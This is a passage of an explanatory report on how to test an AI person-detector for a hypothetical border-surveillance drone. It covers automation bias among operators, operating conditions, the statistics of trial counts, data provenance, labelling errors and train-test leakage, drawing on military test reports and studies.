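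Low precision creates a further difficulty, even for a guard who understands the system well. With 11 out of 12 alerts false, a guard who dismissed every alert without looking would be right 92 percent of the time. People also get worse at spotting targets when targets are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) measured this in people who label data, and in one of its studies individuals missed more than half of the targets when only 10 percent of the items were targets. About 8 percent of the guard's alerts are real. If the guard also missed half of those, the team would catch only 4 or 5 of the 10 crossers, although the detector's recall is 90 percent. Trained guards may do much better than labellers, but a force that accepts low precision to get high recall may still lose some of that recall when guards dismiss real alerts.

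*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence on automation bias in a military group. The study compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each person had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then offered advice, which was sometimes wrong, and the person could change their answer. In the easier rounds, people could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. When the AI was wrong in those rounds, cadets changed their answer to follow it about 8 percent of the time, and the public about 18 percent, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores.

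According to the paper, both groups also rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. That figure probably overstates disuse, because people were counted as following advice only if they changed their answer. The number of trials is about what one would expect if all the easier rounds with AI advice were included, so the 45 percent seems to include people who had agreed with the advice from the start.

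Cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the instructions said the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6 percent of the time when they said testing was still under way. The wording made almost no difference to how often the public changed their answers. If border guards behave like the cadets, what the force tells them about its test results will affect how they treat the alerts. The two groups are only loosely comparable, because the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the cadets did much better in the practice rounds.

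Disuse can be as deadly as automation bias. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output.

*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* summarises five experiments on face matching, which resembles the guard's task of confirming what a picture shows. Carragher and Hancock gave people a simulated face-recognition system that was right more than 90 percent of the time. People did better with its help than without it, but worse than the system would have done alone, because they overturned correct answers and failed to fix wrong ones. The border force still needs the guard, because a detector whose alerts are wrong 11 times out of 12 can't sensibly send out patrols by itself. But the guard's contribution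 could shrink, or even become negative, as the detector improves.

There is also evidence that automation bias is not inevitable. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not, all four of which used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Among the nine, those that also used experts on suitable tasks found much weaker effects, while five used online crowd workers, who had little reason to check carefully. Results from students and volunteers may therefore exaggerate the problem for experienced guards, and a force can find out only by testing its own guards.

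### Whether a human check makes the AI's errors tolerable

One argument for fielding an imperfect detector is that its errors do little harm because a person checks its output. This argument holds only if that person can see the errors, has time to act on them, and doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the detector.

A guard can recognize many false alerts by zooming in with the camera, for example when the detector has mistaken a boulder for a person. When the detector misses a person, as with the fog in the valley, the guard has no alert to check. Vinaykumar and Kamasani ran three detectors on 300 real night-time drone images containing 759 people, and only 2 of those people were found. A thermal camera would find more people in the dark, but not all of them. The guard could also watch the raw video, but the force bought the detector partly to avoid the need for that.

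Some false alerts are also hard to recognise. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), people rated an AI that marked pedestrians in images taken for driverless trains. When it marked someone who appeared only as a tiny black dot in the distance, they praised it for seeing what they couldn't. The praise was deserved, because the AI raised no false alarms in that experiment. A guard looking at a dot 2 pixels wide that the AI has marked as a walker can't check it by eye either, but in this case the AI may have marked a bush.

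Whether the guard has time to check each alert depends on how the alerts are spaced. About 109 alerts in a ten-hour night averages one every five and a half minutes, but a flock coming over a ridge could set off 30 in two minutes, and a smuggler might walk in behind it. The effort of checking matters too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people doing an annotation task with AI suggestions were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. If the guard can confirm an alert with one click but has to steer the camera to investigate it, the screen design encourages quick confirmation. Showing an enlarged picture automatically would remove some of that effort.

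The requirement for independent errors is the weakest part of the argument. Suppose the guard also watches the raw video and would find 70 percent of crossers unaided. If the guard's misses were unrelated to the detector's, the two together would miss only 10 percent of 30 percent, or 3 percent of crossers. But a person the detector misses is likely to be distant, half hidden or dressed in white on snow, which also makes them harder for the guard to see. If the guard misses everyone the detector misses, the two together miss 10 percent, the same as the detector alone.

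The AI can also cause the operator's mistakes. In *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025) tested 17 people on a drone surveillance task in virtual reality, with funding from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. As the drone approached each object, a marker appeared over it, red if the AI classed it as a target and blue if it did not. The participants knew that the AI could be wrong, and they had 2.5 seconds to decide for themselves whether the object was a target. When the marker was wrong in low light, they were right only 43.5 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

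The researchers then combined the recorded answers into simulated teams of eight that decided by majority vote. These teams were right 99 percent of the time when the marker was right and 42.6 percent of the time when it was wrong. Adding people gave no protection against a wrong marker, because it had misled most of them. In the labelling study, pooling more judgements also did not reduce misses when targets made up 10 percent of the items and most individuals were missing them.

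The virtual-reality study was small, its teams never met, and it had no trials without a marker to show how well people do unaided. Its averages also imply that only about one marker in six was wrong. A guard whose alerts are nearly all false would probably trust them much less than the participants trusted the markers. The study is a closer parallel to the times when the border system raises no alert for an object. The system is then right 9,890 times out of 9,891, so a guard has good reason to stop looking. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Their own experiment could not measure failures to act when no alert appears.

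To measure how much the human check helps, testers have to include AI errors on purpose. They could replay recorded nights to guards on a normal shift, with some true alerts removed and some false ones added, while other guards watch the same nights without any alerts. Comparing both groups with the detector's own results would show how many crossers guards spot that the detector misses, how many they wrongly dismiss, and how often guards and detector miss the same person. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends measuring trust and workload as well as the outcome, and says human monitoring must still work when people are overloaded, tired or bored.

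Testers should also record whether the guard looks at the evidence before deciding. *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* describes a suitable design, in which people searched satellite data for troop movements with an AI that was right either 67 or 84 percent of the time. They could accept its classification or open the data behind it. Logging the guard's choice in the same way would reveal a habit of confirming alerts without checking the evidence, even on nights when every alert was right.

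Many airports already test their X-ray screeners during normal work. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, software adds pictures of weapons or bombs to the images of real bags. This makes targets less rare, gives the screeners feedback and measures how many threats they catch. A border force could insert recordings of people walking into its live drone feed in the same way. If it added them after the detector, as ready-made alerts, it would measure only the guard's mistakes. Adding them to the raw video would test the detector as well, provided that it responded to the inserted people as it would to real ones. Either way, the software would have to tell the guard that the alert was a test before a patrol set out.

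## Operating conditions and the number of trials they demand

A minimum recall means little unless the contract also states the conditions in which the drone must reach it. These conditions make up the operating envelope, and the longer the list, the more test flights the force has to pay for.

The operating limits of the aircraft itself can be stated briefly. The Federation of American Scientists gives the early Predator drone's weather limits as a 15-knot crosswind at take-off, light turbulence, no rain and no icing. Clear limits can still be too narrow for the mission. In 2001 the Pentagon's test office judged the Predator neither effective nor suitable, partly because rain and other mild weather limited its use, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Little Predator That Could*.

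The detector needs its own operating envelope, because an aircraft can fly through haze that hides a person on foot from its camera. The detector's envelope for the invented drone might look like this.

| Condition | Values | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor mode | Day camera, thermal camera, both together | 3 |
| Terrain | Bare rock, grass, forest edge, snow | 4 |
| Height above ground | 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 metres | 3 |
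| Weather | Clear, haze, rain, falling snow | 4 |
| Light | Day, twilight, night | 3 |
| Target behaviour | Walking, running, crawling, standing still, moving among livestock | 5 |

Multiplying the numbers in the last column gives 2,160 combinations. Leaving out the day camera at night, when it finds almost nobody, removes only 240 of them. Each value also needs a definition that a tester can check on the day of the trial. For example, "haze" might mean visibility between 4 and 10 km, in which case anything thicker would fall outside the envelope.

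These conditions can make a working detector useless. Vinaykumar and Kamasani altered clear photographs with optical models of smoke, dust, darkness and similar conditions. In simulated low light, none of their three detectors found anyone at any threshold.

### Jamming, heat, ice and vibration

The table leaves out several things that happen to the drone itself and reach the AI indirectly.

Jamming the radio link does not affect a detector that runs on board the drone, but the detector's alerts may arrive late or not at all. If the detector runs on the ground, jamming also degrades its input, because the drone has to compress the video more to fit the weaker link, and a person on foot who is only two pixels wide is among the first details lost.

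When a drone loses satellite navigation, it estimates its position from its own motion, and the growing error shifts the detections it places on the map. If the error reaches 300 metres, a person walking 800 metres from the border could appear to be 1,100 metres away. The alert rule covers only the last kilometre, so the guard would get no alert even though the detector had found the person. Testers would record a success if they scored the detector's bounding boxes, but a miss if they scored alerts.

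Heat causes at least three problems. Sun-warmed rock reduces contrast in the thermal image. A hot processor slows down, so the detector handles fewer frames per second and the tracker has longer gaps to bridge. Heat can also drain the power supply. Defense One's *Report details deficiencies in UAV testing* (2016) described an overheating problem in the newest Reaper drones, whose batteries ran down in hot-weather deployment.

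Ice on the lens blurs the picture, and ice on the wings can end the flight. Vibration also blurs the picture. At full zoom, each pixel of the invented drone's camera covers about a thousandth of a degree, so a shake of one hundredth of a degree while the shutter is open spreads every point over about 10 pixels, slightly more than the walker's width.

If testers treat each of these five stresses as either present or absent, the 2,160 combinations become 69,120. Even that list would be incomplete. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter on the Department of the Air Force, states that models in service are certain to encounter conditions missing from their training data.

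### How many crossings it takes to show a given recall

Let one trial be one person crossing once, whom the system either flags or misses. Suppose the testers run *n* independent trials and the system flags everyone. If its real recall were *R*, the chance of such a clean run would be *R*ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that recall is at least *R*, the testers need that chance to be no more than 0.05, which gives

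*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln *R*.

| Minimum recall | Trials with no misses | Trials for all 2,160 combinations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 29 | 62,640 |
| 0.95 | 59 | 127,440 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 645,840 |

A single miss raises the first figure from 29 to 46, and a second miss raises it to 61.

Twenty-nine trials are the minimum, and the detector must pass them all. A detector with a true detection rate of 95 percent has only a 23 percent chance of getting through 29 crossings without a miss, so this test would usually reject a detector better than the one the force asked for. To give that detector about a four-in-five chance of passing, while still guarding against one with a rate below 90 percent, testers need about 180 crossings and can allow up to 11 misses.

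No force could run enough trials to reach even the smallest of these totals. The National Academies chapter reports that the US Air Force's 412th Test Wing flies about 90 aircraft and just over 1,900 test missions a year. At ten crossings per flight, 62,640 crossings would take the whole wing more than three years, and the next software update would put the results in doubt. The five added stresses raise the total to more than two million crossings.

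Testing every combination would also give unreliable results. With 29 crossings in each, a detector whose recall is just under 0.90 in every combination should fail all 2,160 tests, but it would pass about 100 by chance. A detector with a recall of 0.95 in every combination should pass them all, but it would fail about 1,670.

The force can choose which claim it wants to support. If testers draw 29 crossings at random from a typical year's conditions, a run without failures supports a claim about the yearly average, which can hide very poor performance in winter. Supporting a separate claim for each pairing of terrain and light level takes 12 groups of 29, or 348 crossings, with the other conditions varying at random within each group. That test campaign would be large but feasible, though it would still provide little evidence about more specific cases, such as people crawling through snow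 in the rain.

### Why 30,000 frames are not 30,000 trials

Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so a detector that misses a person on foot in one frame will probably miss them in the next. Scoring 300 frames from each of 100 flights therefore produces 30,000 results but fewer than 30,000 independent trials.

Statisticians measure this with the within-flight correlation, *ρ*. It is 0 if frames from the same flight are no more alike than frames from different flights, and 1 if every frame in a flight gives the same result. With *m* frames per flight and *N* frames in all, the effective sample size is

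*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

If *ρ* is 0.5, the 30,000 frames are equivalent to 30,000 / 150.5, or about 200, independent trials. Scoring ten times as many frames from the same flights would add less than one independent trial, because each flight can count as at most 1/*ρ* trials, which here is two. Increasing the number of independent trials therefore requires more flights. If the measured recall is 90 percent, a tester who ignored the correlation would report a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points when the true margin is about 4.

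Venkat and Anjali found this problem in HIT-UAV, a public collection of thermal images taken from drones. Its 2,898 frames appear to come from 39 recording sessions, and the published split puts frames from every session into both the training set and the test set. On that split, their own small detector found 32.7 percent of people. When they held out whole sessions for testing, it found 12.3 percent. They had to infer the sessions from frame numbers, and they warn that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of near-duplicate frames. Still, the gap shows how much a developer could raise test scores by using the loophole in the American "no common instance" rule.

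They therefore calculated their margins of error by resampling sessions instead of frames. The standard detector YOLO11n found 54.5 percent of the 12,312 labelled people, with a 95 percent interval from 49.9 to 58.9. If each person had been an independent trial, the margin would have been less than one percentage point either way. The actual interval is about as wide as 470 independent trials would give. Their mountain photographs contain 3,091 people but cover only 15 locations, and the interval for one YOLO11n result on those photographs ran from 38 to 61 percent.

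Ten different people crossing during one flight are better evidence than 300 frames of the same person, but the ten crossings still share that night's weather and camera settings. The 348 crossings should therefore come from as many separate flights as the budget allows.

### Getting more from each flight

Testers have several ways to reduce the number of flights, and each depends on an assumption that could be wrong.

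The cheapest way to reduce the number of trials is to vary several conditions at once. In a designed experiment, testers choose the combinations in advance so that they can separate the effect of each condition, and every flight adds information about all of them. They then fit a model, often a logistic regression, in which each condition multiplies the odds of detection. For the invented drone, a simple model has 17 numbers to estimate instead of 2,160.

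Suppose the detector finds 95 percent of people on bare rock by day, odds of 19 to 1. Snow alone divides the odds by 4, which lowers recall to 83 percent, and night alone divides them by 3, which lowers it to 86 percent. For snow at night, the model divides the odds by 12 and predicts 61 percent recall without any test flights in those conditions. This assumes that snow reduces the odds by the same factor in the dark as in daylight. On a thermal camera it may reduce them much less, because a warm body stands out against cold ground. Testers can let every pair of conditions interact, but they must then estimate 122 numbers, which takes far more data. They can check the model's predictions with a few flights in combinations that were not used to fit it.

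Combinatorial testing aims to find failures rather than estimate a rate. Software picks a short list of cases in which every pair of values from different conditions occurs together at least once. The envelope contains 200 such pairs, and each case covers 15 of them. The list needs at least 20 cases, because each of the five behaviours must be paired with each of the four terrains.

Testing every pair of settings works well for faults that appear whenever two settings coincide, such as a program that crashes when the thermal camera is on in rain. It can easily miss a fault that appears only when three coincide, because there are 60 combinations of sensor mode, terrain and behaviour, and 20 cases can include at most 20 of them. Covering every set of three requires at least 80 cases. A detector's failures are also partly random, so if it finds half the people in some case, a single crossing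 will reveal the weakness only half the time. Each case therefore needs repeated crossings, and running 29 in each of the 20 cases would require 580.

Testers can also pool data from similar combinations of conditions. Suppose the system flags 3 of 5 people who crawl over snow at twilight. Five trials are too few for that 60 percent to mean much on its own. If similar combinations average 90 percent, and resemble each other closely enough for that average to count as 20 trials, the combined estimate is (3 + 18) / (5 + 20), or 84 percent. This is a better estimate if the system handles crawling over snow about as well as it handles similar combinations. If it performs much worse there, pooling hides most of the problem. Testers should report the raw result beside the estimate and use spare flights to retest combinations where the two differ substantially.

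Sequential testing saves flights by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Testers keep a running score, adding 0.054 for each person the detector flags and subtracting 0.693 for each person it misses. The detector passes if the score reaches 2.77 and fails if it falls to −1.56. These values match the risks of the 180-crossing test. A detector that misses no one passes after 52 crossings. On average, the test takes about 115 crossings to reach a decision on a detector that finds 95 percent of people, and about 65 on one that finds 90 percent.

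But the order of the trials now matters. If the testers fly all their summer crossings first, the detector may pass before it has been tested in snow. They have to mix the conditions from the beginning, which is awkward when snow comes only in winter, or run a separate test for each season. They also have to fix the stopping rule in advance, since a team that stops when the results look good will pass too many bad detectors.

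### Mixing simulation with live flight

The American manual allows testers to mix live equipment, simulators and simulated forces, a method called live, virtual and constructive testing. On the border, a real drone could watch real walkers while a computer added a simulated flock and alerts from a second, simulated drone to the guard's screen. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems recommends this method. The *2024 Annual Report* (2024) of DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, says a simulator made an adequate test of the F-35 fighter possible by running dense-threat scenarios that could not be staged in open air.

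The number of live flights a simulator can save depends on how closely its results track real ones. Suppose the testers recreate every live crossing in the simulator and then simulate many thousands more. If the live and simulated results have a correlation of *r*, each live crossing is worth up to 1 / (1 − *r*²) crossings. At a correlation of 0.9, 100 live crossings are worth at most about 526. At 0.5 they are worth at most 133, which may not justify the cost of the simulator.

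That gain applies only to conditions in which the testers have also flown. In conditions with no live flights, the result depends entirely on the simulator, including the realism of its imagery. Simulation may be more useful for choosing which conditions to fly in. The guidebook's methods include an automated search for outliers, and a border force could simulate all 2,160 combinations, pick the 30 with the worst results and test those with real walkers.

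Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, propose treating everything from early simulations to field trials as one body of evidence. Their worked example is software that finds people and vehicles in drone video, tracks them and places them on a map, much as the invented drone does. To get results at several levels of realism, they blurred the original video in two ways, filmed vehicles with both a basic drone and a better one, and compared video-game scenes with combat footage. A heatmap of the errors showed that most missing or incorrect detections lay near the edges of the picture, which is useful for a guard to know. They did not develop a way to combine the levels into one estimate, and they write that existing methods from fields such as materials design still need adapting, so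 a programme can't yet use the paper to work out how many live flights it can safely skip.

### What published tests of surveillance drones achieved

The most informative public example is an operational test of the RQ-21A Blackjack, a small US Marine Corps surveillance drone. Operators identified objects on the video without AI, but the statistical problem was the same. DOT&E's *RQ-21A Blackjack Small Tactical Unmanned Aircraft System (STUAS)* (2015) reports that Navy testers used a designed experiment that varied the distance to the target and the camera angle. The day camera had to let operators correctly classify half of all one-metre objects, such as rifles and shovels, from about 1,300 metres. A regression model gave these results at that distance, with 80 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

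| Sensor | Desert | At sea |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Day camera | 41% (24–60) | 43% (24–64) |
| Thermal camera | 48% (34–63) | 11% (4–25) |

DOT&E concluded that the day camera had failed its requirement. That is probably correct, but both intervals extend well above 50 percent. The desert interval is about as wide as one from a dozen independent trials.

Averaging the results from both environments would have hidden the thermal camera's 11 percent at sea. DOT&E suggests that the ocean's even temperature interfered with the camera's automatic focus. The camera still met its requirement, which covered only vehicle-sized objects, because operators classified those correctly every time.

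The test also revealed a condition that few people would think to include in an operating envelope, which is where the aircraft circles relative to its target. The Blackjack's camera has a clear view only when the aircraft circles directly above the target. In 28 of 32 missions, ground units asked it to circle off to one side, where the fuselage blocked the view for 5 to 30 seconds at a time and the automatic tracker lost its lock. No number of extra trials from directly overhead would have revealed this problem, which emerged because real users were giving the orders.

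Bad weather and breakdowns also reduce how much testing gets done. The Blackjack's testers planned 348 flight hours and got 233.6, after a crash on the first flight and repeated breakdowns. For the much larger MQ-4C Triton, the Navy planned nine flights and 192 hours over three weeks, but completed five flights and 58.6 hours in about ten months. DOT&E's *MQ-4C* (2019) attributes the shortfall to poor reliability, an immature system and the weather. If the border force needs 348 crossings and loses a third of its flying, as the Blackjack's testers did, it has to schedule about 520.

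The Navy has since fielded five more Triton configurations with no operational testing of their effectiveness. DOT&E's *MQ-4C Triton* (2025) says the effects of those changes on the imagery mission are "not known".

Recent trials of AI detectors rarely give separate figures for each operating condition. *End-to-End Real-Time Drone-Based Person Detection Framework Using Deep Learning* (2026) records the height, camera angle and frame rate of flights over a university campus in India, but it describes detection performance only in words, so readers cannot calculate recall. *Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment* (2025) compared predicted with actual detections and found that they followed the same trend on the first flight. The next three flights were higher, and the researchers could not distinguish individual people in the images. The fifth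 flight had too few labels, and one search mission produced only seven. Even a perfect score on seven independent trials would show only that recall was at least 65 percent.

Venkat and Anjali flew drones over a woodland trail that none of their models had been trained on, and measured how often the person was among a detector's 16 strongest candidates. For a person walking, filmed from 117 metres, YOLO11n achieved this in up to 92 percent of frames. For a person in earth-coloured clothes who stayed still, filmed from 30 to 117 metres, the share was between 0 and 7.5 percent. The footage comes from two days at one site, so it can't establish recall at other sites, but the gap is wide enough to justify keeping "standing still" in the envelope. The gap also suggests adding clothing as a condition, and three kinds would triple the number of combinations.

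### Finding somewhere to jam a drone

Jamming is the hardest condition to test, because a jammer that disturbs the drone can also disturb airliners and mobile phones. An American programme may need approval from both aviation and communications regulators, and many military ranges lack the equipment. Defense News' *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (2025) describes how the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, searched for a test site for about a year. Ukraine was its first choice, but political strain made approval unlikely. Other countries had restrictions much like those in the United States, so the unit settled on a remote range in Alaska.

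Five companies tested drones and radios under jamming for four days in June 2025, and most had never flown their systems outside a laboratory. Several struggled at first to hold a target or follow a route, partly because of the jamming and partly because their technology was immature. Defense News' *Jammed and confused* (2025) reports that at least one aircraft was an attack drone, so the trial is better evidence about flying under jamming than about surveillance.

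Much of the soldiers' jamming equipment was more than 20 years old and had little effect on the control links, so the testers moved on to jamming satellite navigation. A company whose link survived that week therefore learned little about whether it would withstand modern jammers. The organisers welcomed the site's nearly 21 hours of daylight because it allowed longer test days, but it would be a drawback for testing a border drone, since nobody could test jamming in the dark.

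Access has since become easier, at least in policy. AP's *Army opens Michigan test range to small companies* (2026) reports that Army Secretary Dan Driscoll said getting onto a range could take a company 12 to 18 months, and promised access within 30 days of a request. In August 2026 the Army opened four American ranges to industry and arranged for a fifth in Morocco. The U.S. Army's *Army opens premier test ranges to private industry for rapid innovation* (2026) also announced a week of testing under jamming in September at Camp Grayling, Michigan. The Army expects to repeat this every quarter, but doesn't guarantee companies the place or date they want. Brest (2026), in *Army expands test ranges available for drone companies in Indiana*, reports that two more sites joined the scheme in October. If the quarterly schedule holds, a winter session in Michigan might let companies test under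 jamming and in snow in the same week.

More test ranges will help less than they could if each test records its data differently. Defense One's *The Pentagon replicated a Ukrainian-style drone attack in Florida* (2026) reports that various parts of the US military ran 67 tests of defences against drones between September and December 2025. Brigadier General Matt Ross, who leads the Pentagon's work in that area, said that officials could not see the data in a form that let them make informed comparisons between systems at different sites. Surveillance testers would have the same problem pooling results across ranges unless every team logged the same conditions and defined haze, twilight and a missed person in the same way.

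## Where the training data came from

No force can fly enough crossings to test every combination of conditions, so testers also need to know what data the detector was trained on. If the training images contain no snow, for example, testers know to make the first test flights over snowy ground.

Provenance is the record of where data came from, who handled it and what they changed. It is separate from quality (whether the images are sharp and have correct labels) and representativeness (whether they resemble what the drone will see on its mission). The company behind the invented drone's detector could have complete records of all its summer frames but no images of a snowbound pass. It might also buy excellent thermal video of people crossing snow from a dealer who can't say who filmed it. That video could improve the detector a great deal, but the testers couldn't tell whether it came from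 the same flights as their own test images, whether the force may legally use it, or whether someone had tampered with it.

### One clip, from camera to training set

Suppose the drone's thermal camera films a person crouching beside a wall at two in the morning on 8 July. It films for 20 seconds at 25 frames a second, producing 500 frames. The drone should log the flight number, time, position, height and camera settings as it films, and someone should note the weather, because nobody can reliably reconstruct these details later.

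The ground station then copies the file to the company's server. A log should record who made each copy and when, along with the file's hash, a short code calculated from the contents that changes if even one pixel changes. These records form a chain of custody. Matching hashes show that nobody altered the file between two points, but they don't show that it was genuine to begin with.

Next, a security officer decides whether the clip may leave the military network. A developer of AI drones for Ukraine's National Guard, who goes by "Walrus", warns in Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* (2026) that training images can contain highly sensitive information about areas of operation, tactics and targeting. The officer may therefore remove the time and coordinates, but testers need them to work out whether two clips came from one flight. A good compromise is to replace them with a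 code for the flight, a terrain type and a light level, and to record what the officer removed.

Two labellers draw a box around the person in one frame per second, or 20 frames in all. The company should keep their written instructions and record who drew each box and every disagreement. An engineer cleans the data by deleting four blurred frames, and should record which ones and why. If the engineer also deletes blurred frames from the test images, the detector's score will be too high, because many images taken in flight are blurred.

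Augmentation means adding altered copies of frames. A program makes a mirrored version and a darker version of each remaining frame, which turns 16 frames into 48. It should link each copy to its original. Finally, the company splits its data into training, validation and test sets, and records which set each flight's frames went into.

The Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems lists augmentation before splitting the data into training and test sets. A developer who followed that order and shuffled the frames could put an image of a crouching person in the training set and its mirror image in the test set. Assigning all the frames from each flight to one set before altering any of them is safer.

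### A data card for the border drone

A data card condenses this history into a page or two. For the invented drone's training set, it might look like this.

| Entry | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Source | 40 company flights over two valleys; the company's data manager is the contact |
| Purpose | Teaching a detector to find people and vehicles from 1,000 to 2,000 metres |
| Dates | June to September |
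| Images and labels | 60,000 frames, half from each camera; "person" covers anyone at least 6 pixels tall, such as a walker on a scree slope |
| Changes | One frame kept per second; 20,000 originals, each with a mirrored and a darker copy; no simulated images |
| Known limits | No snow; the same 12 employees play all the walkers; a spot check found 4 percent of people unlabelled |
| Rights | The company owns the footage; the force may inspect it but not pass it on |

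The first six rows follow the guidebook's list of what a card should ideally include. The row on rights is an addition, because a force that retrains the detector later will need to know whether it may reuse the images. The card also shows that the 60,000 frames are really 20,000, from only 40 flights.

The developer writes the card, so testers should also examine the data themselves. Under the guidebook, they verify a dataset by checking whether the data are correct and correctly labelled, in a suitable format, consistently scaled, relevant, plentiful and varied enough, and free from poisoning and unwanted bias. The summer frames would pass on format and scale, but the unlabelled people are labelling errors, and 12 walkers may not provide enough variety.

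Testers validate the training data by checking whether they cover the whole mission, whether events occur in realistic proportions, and whether someone has labelled every feature that matters to the mission. A set of summer frames, for example, does not cover winter patrols. Testers also check whether any synthetic data are equivalent to real data, and whether the programme has dealt with secrecy, privacy and ownership.

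Even for summer use, the training images might include too few without people. A company that pays labellers by the frame has a reason to discard pictures of empty hillsides, which would leave a person in nearly every remaining image. The guidebook uses the term "giraffing" for when a model trained on too many pictures of giraffes reports giraffes that aren't there. Similarly, a detector trained on few images of empty hillsides may report people who aren't there.

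A Pentagon instruction requires verification, validation and accreditation of data but leaves the details to the services. When the Department of Defense published its guidebook in February 2025, there was no official guidance on how to comply. The department expected testers to insist on doing the accreditation themselves for any data set aside for independent tests.

### When the labels are wrong

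A few random mistakes among thousands of training labels usually do little harm, because the correct labels outweigh them. Consistent mistakes are worse. If labellers never draw boxes around people who are lying down, the detector learns not to detect them.

Labelling errors in the test set distort the score. Suppose 1,000 people appear in the test images and the labellers box 900 of them. The detector finds 810 of those 900, so the testers report a recall of 90 percent. If it also finds 90 of the 100 unlabelled people, its true recall is also 90 percent, but the scoring program counts those 90 detections as false alarms. If it finds none of the 100, its true recall is 81 percent. The second case is plausible because a person too faint for a labeller to see is often hard for a detector to find too.

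Testers can estimate how many people two labellers both missed by having them work separately and comparing their boxes. If the first boxes 80 people, the second boxes 70, and 60 of those are the same people, then the second found 75 percent of the people the first found. If the second also found 75 percent of everyone in the images, there are about 70 / 0.75, or 93, people in total. The two labellers boxed 90 between them, so both missed about three. The estimate will be too low if both tend to miss the same people. For staged crossings, testers can avoid this problem by giving the walkers satellite trackers, which record each person's position even when no one can see them in the image.

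Adding images of empty hillsides makes a dataset more realistic but may also make the labels less accurate, because people miss more targets when targets are rare.

### When test images leak into training

Leakage occurs when information from the test images reaches the model during training. With drone video, the usual cause is splitting the data by frame, which the American "no common instance" rule allows. Suppose the company keeps one frame per second, shuffles them and puts five-sixths in the training set. A typical test frame has two neighbours, each one second away. The chance that neither is in the training set is 1/6 × 1/6, or about 3 percent. The detector was therefore trained on a labelled near-copy of about 97 percent of the test frames.

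The guidebook advises testers to verify that the sets are statistically similar, and shuffling frames is the easiest way to make them similar. Splitting by flight gives less similar sets, especially with only 40 flights, because all the hazy days might end up in one set. The developer can reduce this problem by grouping the flights by terrain and light, then drawing whole flights from each group. In cross-validation, a developer divides the data into several parts and trains repeatedly, leaving out a different part each time. Each part should also consist of whole flights.

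Training and test images can be too similar even when they come from separate flights. If the same 12 employees walk through the same two valleys every time, the test images show people and terrain that also appear in the training set. Reserving one valley and a few of the walkers for testing would give a more realistic score. Testers can check for leakage by comparing flight codes, or by having a program search the training set for the closest match to each test image.

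### The trade in Ukrainian combat footage

A company with only 40 flights of its own may want to buy more footage, such as drone video from the war in Ukraine. DefenseScoop's *Data from 'half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage'* (June 2026) reported that Enabled Intelligence, a data-labelling company in Virginia, was offering more than 500,000 hours of this video. Its chief executive, Peter Kant, said the footage was already labelled and available to approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries. The company also has a contract worth up to $708 million to label data for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, work that supports Maven.

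At 25 frames a second, 500,000 hours of video contains 45 billion frames. Labelling just one frame per second by hand, at ten seconds each, would take 5 million hours, or about 2,500 working years. So software probably drew many of the boxes, or the labels cover only a sample of the frames. Either could be reasonable, but a buyer should ask which it is, because boxes drawn by another detector will include that detector's mistakes.

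Kant did not disclose where the footage came from, so the border force can't fill in the first row of its data card. It also can't rule out that the test footage it buys from a second supplier contains the same clips.

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* describes the government's own platform, Avengers Labs, which has 5 million annotated frames, most of them from the battle-management system DELTA. They show tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and aircraft. In *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data*, the ministry says its annotated frames come from tens of thousands of combat flights. This makes them much more varied than continuous video from a few flights, although 5 million frames would make only about 56 hours of video.

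Developers who join send their training and validation code to the platform, which trains the model without giving them the images or letting them copy or extract any data. The ministry's inspector general, Yurii Myronenko, explains this arrangement in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI*. The legal basis is Resolution No. 310 of March 2026. According to *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector* (2026), a summary by the law firm Asters, each company signs a non-exclusive agreement that fixes the territory and period of use, and Ukrainian companies pay nothing. A border force that buys a detector trained this way should check that the agreement covers its border and that the developer will still have access when the detector needs retraining.

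Foreign defence authorities can join by agreement. Britain signed an agreement on 24 August 2026 and is due to be the first foreign partner, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*. A defence source told Rozouvan that Britain is also considering using the data for decision support (*UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*, 2026).

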